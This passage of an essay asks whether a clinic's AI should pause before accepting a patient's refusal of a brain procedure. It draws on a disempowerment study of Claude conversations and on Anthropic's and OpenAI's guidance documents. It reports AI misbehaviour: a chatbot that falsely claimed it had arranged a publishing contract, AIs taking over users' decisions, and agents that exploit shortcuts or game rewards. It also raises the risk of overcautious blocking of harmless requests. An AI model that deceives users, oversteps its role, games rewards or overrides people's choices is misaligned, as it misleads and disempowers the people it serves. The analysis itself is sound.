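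A single policy has the great advantage that people can measure and correct it. An auditor who found the 32 percent could publish the figure, and the clinic could change the setting for everyone the same evening, whereas retraining thousands of officers would take years. That ease is also a reason to control who may change the setting, because raising the false-flag rate from 5 to 6 percent would put another 98,000 settled refusals on hold.

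### How often AI takes over people's judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often conversations with an AI risk weakening a person's control over her own beliefs, values and actions. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. One AI model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A second rated the risk in the rest from "none" to "severe", so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages.

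Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of distortion. In "reality distortion", the AI might leave a person with false beliefs, for example by agreeing that her colleagues are spying on her. In "value judgment distortion", she lets the AI decide what is right or what matters. In "action distortion", she hands over personal decisions, such as by sending her partner messages the AI wrote. Because a transcript rarely shows a person's real values, they mostly measured the potential for these harms.

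Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health and wellness, and under 1 percent of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message because "it wasn't me". They found people acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and taking actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets taking an AI's advice may never return to say so.

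A conversation about a memory procedure falls in or near the health category, where the risk is well above average. This gives the clinic some reason to check refusals, because a chatbot at home might have talked the woman into hers. But it gives a stronger reason to be careful about who does the checking. If the AI pauses to tell her that most people like her would want the procedure, it invites her to let it decide what matters to her. Sharma and colleagues hold that an AI risks disempowering a person when it replaces her value judgments with its own, even if the aim is to help.

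Roughly one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. If the same share held among the 10 million refusals, about 33,000 would come from such people. They have the most to gain from a careful check and are probably the easiest to pressure. The risk of disempowerment generally rose with vulnerability, though the study can't show that one caused the other.

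A clinic also can't rely on patients' ratings to judge whether its AI respects them, because a patient might give the top rating to a conversation in which the AI made her decision for her. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average.

The study's methods also show how hard it would be to build the check in the calculation above. The filter kept almost 90 percent of the conversations that mattered, so catching 80 percent of unsettled refusals may be realistic. On a sample that people also rated, more than 95 percent of the AI's ratings were within one level of theirs. But the scale has only four levels, and at the clinic one level could be the difference between letting the woman go and holding her refusal.

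### What developers ask of their systems

*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, says that Claude should treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". It also says that being helpful means more than following instructions or pleasing the user, and should reflect care for people's deeper interests and intentions. The first passage supports accepting the woman's refusal. Under the second, caring about her intentions is at least as much a reason to ask what she meant as to overrule her.

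Anthropic is firmer about instructions to stop. It tells Claude not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans acting as a check on AI systems", such as when they tell it to stop an action, even if Claude is confident that it is right. The reason is that training is still imperfect, so a version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views. This rule concerns oversight of AI, and Anthropic adds that it doesn't mean doing whatever individual users say, so it doesn't directly cover a patient who declines a procedure. But the reason for the rule applies to her too. An AI that delays acting on her refusal because it is sure she is wrong relies on its own confidence, which may come from the same imperfect training.

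OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it OpenAI's formal framework for how its models behave. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, the Model Spec has a layered hierarchy for settling conflicts between platform, developer and user instructions. Anthropic similarly distinguishes the businesses that build on Claude from the people who use their products. Here the clinic is the business and the woman is only the user, so if the clinic tells its AI to hold every refusal for fourteen days, a hierarchy of this kind could put the clinic's instruction above hers. A regulator who objects to delays would therefore do better to restrict the clinic than to rely on the developer's document.

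Anthropic also says that firm rules, rather than an AI's own judgment, make most sense when mistakes are severe, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the system. A clinic that profits when people accept enhancement has such an incentive, so by Anthropic's reasoning, "a clear refusal takes effect at once" is a good candidate for a rule.

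These texts support pausing before acting more than pausing before refraining. Anthropic gives its strongest protection to instructions to stop, and it justifies its caution partly by saying that humanity must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". A brain operation can be such a mistake, but a person who refuses one can usually change her mind later. Similarly, ordinary software may ask a user to confirm that she wants to delete a file, but not that she wants to keep it. Subscription services are an exception because they ask "Are you sure?" when a customer cancels, but few people think they do this for the customer's benefit.

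It isn't always obvious which course counts as refraining. If a refusal would lead the clinic to destroy the woman's cells, the AI should confirm that step separately, because destroying them is an irreversible action. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant predicted her seizures. After the company that made it collapsed, surgeons removed the implant, and she described the removal as "taking away a part of me". For her, the removal was the intervention. If the woman at the clinic refused a memory implant she already had, the AI should switch it off as soon as that was safe, as with the course of infusions, but taking it out would need her separate consent.

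### Warning, then going ahead

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe something close to the pause in the clinic example, though their case is about sharing data. Suppose a user wants to send her brain data to a company that her AI distrusts. A duty to protect her might lead the AI to refuse, which they think would be paternalistic if she has weighed the risks and decided to go ahead. They suggest the AI should warn her or propose a less invasive option. If it detects confusion or pressure, it should pause and explain more clearly or ask a question. It should proceed once she shows that she understands.

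For a refusal, proceeding would mean recording the refusal and cancelling the appointment. Most of the proposal suits refusals, since the pause responds to a sign of trouble and ends when the trouble does. The requirement that the user show she understands suits them less well. A person deciding whether to share her data loses little if she leaves before the AI is satisfied, because the data stay private. But if the woman at the clinic leaves and the AI treats her refusal as unfinished, it takes her silence as a reason to keep the matter open, and her appointment isn't cancelled. So the AI should let her refusal stand when the conversation ends early.

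The proposal also assumes that an AI can recognise confusion and pressure, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't test. They warn that a protective AI can become too cautious and block harmless requests, just as the check wrongly holds 490,000 people. One of their remedies is to let users adjust the protection. The woman could decide on her first visit whether she wants the AI to question her answers.

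Laukkonen and colleagues, who include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, ask a more general question: when, if ever, may an AI constrain, redirect or resist what a person says she wants, for the sake of her long-term flourishing? They cite Mill among others and leave the question open, saying that it has no purely technical answer. They also ask who has the standing to define flourishing, and to whom anyone would be accountable if the AI got it wrong.

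They do usefully distinguish "consented guidance", in which a person authorises an AI to hold her to goals she has chosen herself, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets or enforces the goals. If the woman had told the AI in January that she wanted help to overcome her fear of doctors, it could remind her of this when she declined in June, but it should do no more than that, because she may have changed her mind since. If she had said nothing of the kind, the AI would be supplying the goal itself.

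Some of their other suggestions are hard to reconcile with this distinction. They want future systems to remember a person's long-term projects and give these priority over "impulsive requests". An AI built this way might treat her quick refusal as an impulse and an old remark about learning Italian as a long-term project, and conclude that she really wants the procedure. To prevent this, it would have to let her decide which of her wishes is the deeper one.

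### Whether to trust an AI with a pause

To pause, an AI only has to ask one question and record the answer. It can use simple words for someone who reads poorly, and it is as patient with the last person of the day as with the first, whereas a busy receptionist may skip the question or ask only people who look confused. This could matter most to disadvantaged people, who, as Ji points out, often have fewer trusted guides and suffer more when a decision goes wrong. The clinic can also save every exchange, so an auditor could read ten thousand pauses and count how many times the AI pressured the patient. The auditor could not do this with conversations at a reception desk.

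The case against trusting an AI to pause starts from the possibility that the pause will turn into something else. The developers' documents can't rule this out, since Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. Laukkonen and colleagues report that existing AI agents tend to exploit shortcuts, although the studies they cite for this are from 2023 and 2024, and systems have changed a great deal since. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a related problem, in which systems meet the letter of a goal in ways nobody intended. If the clinic rewarded its AI for every mistaken refusal it uncovered, the AI could raise its score by asking questions that made people doubt themselves.

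Ji tells of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems and showed them to a chatbot. Over several months, the chatbot went from praising the poems to claiming that it had negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It told him where to meet an agent to sign. He prepared carefully for the meeting, but the contract did not exist. This is a single, extreme case, but it shows a chatbot moving from commenting on a man's poems to claiming to do business for him that it had no power to do.

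In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, the AI ended up directing people's love lives. Over fifty to a hundred or more exchanges, it supplied the exact words of romantic messages and gave instructions such as waiting three to four hours before replying. The users had asked for this, but the AI's role grew one request at a time, and nobody decided at the start that it should be so large. In another group of conversations, users asked the AI for permission to do ordinary things and told it "you know better than me". To these users, even a neutral "Are you sure?" may sound like an order to reconsider.

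None of this tests an AI that is allowed to ask only one question, so it doesn't show that such an AI would overstep. It does suggest that the clinic shouldn't rely on the AI's restraint. A better safeguard is for the booking system to cancel the appointment and record the woman's refusal when she says no, before the AI says anything else. The AI can then ask whether she knew that the effect is permanent. If that changes her mind, her yes counts as a new acceptance and goes through all the checks that an irreversible operation requires. The AI should be able to add notes to the record but not change her answer. If it then talks for twenty minutes instead of ten seconds, it wastes her time, but her refusal stands and she can walk out.
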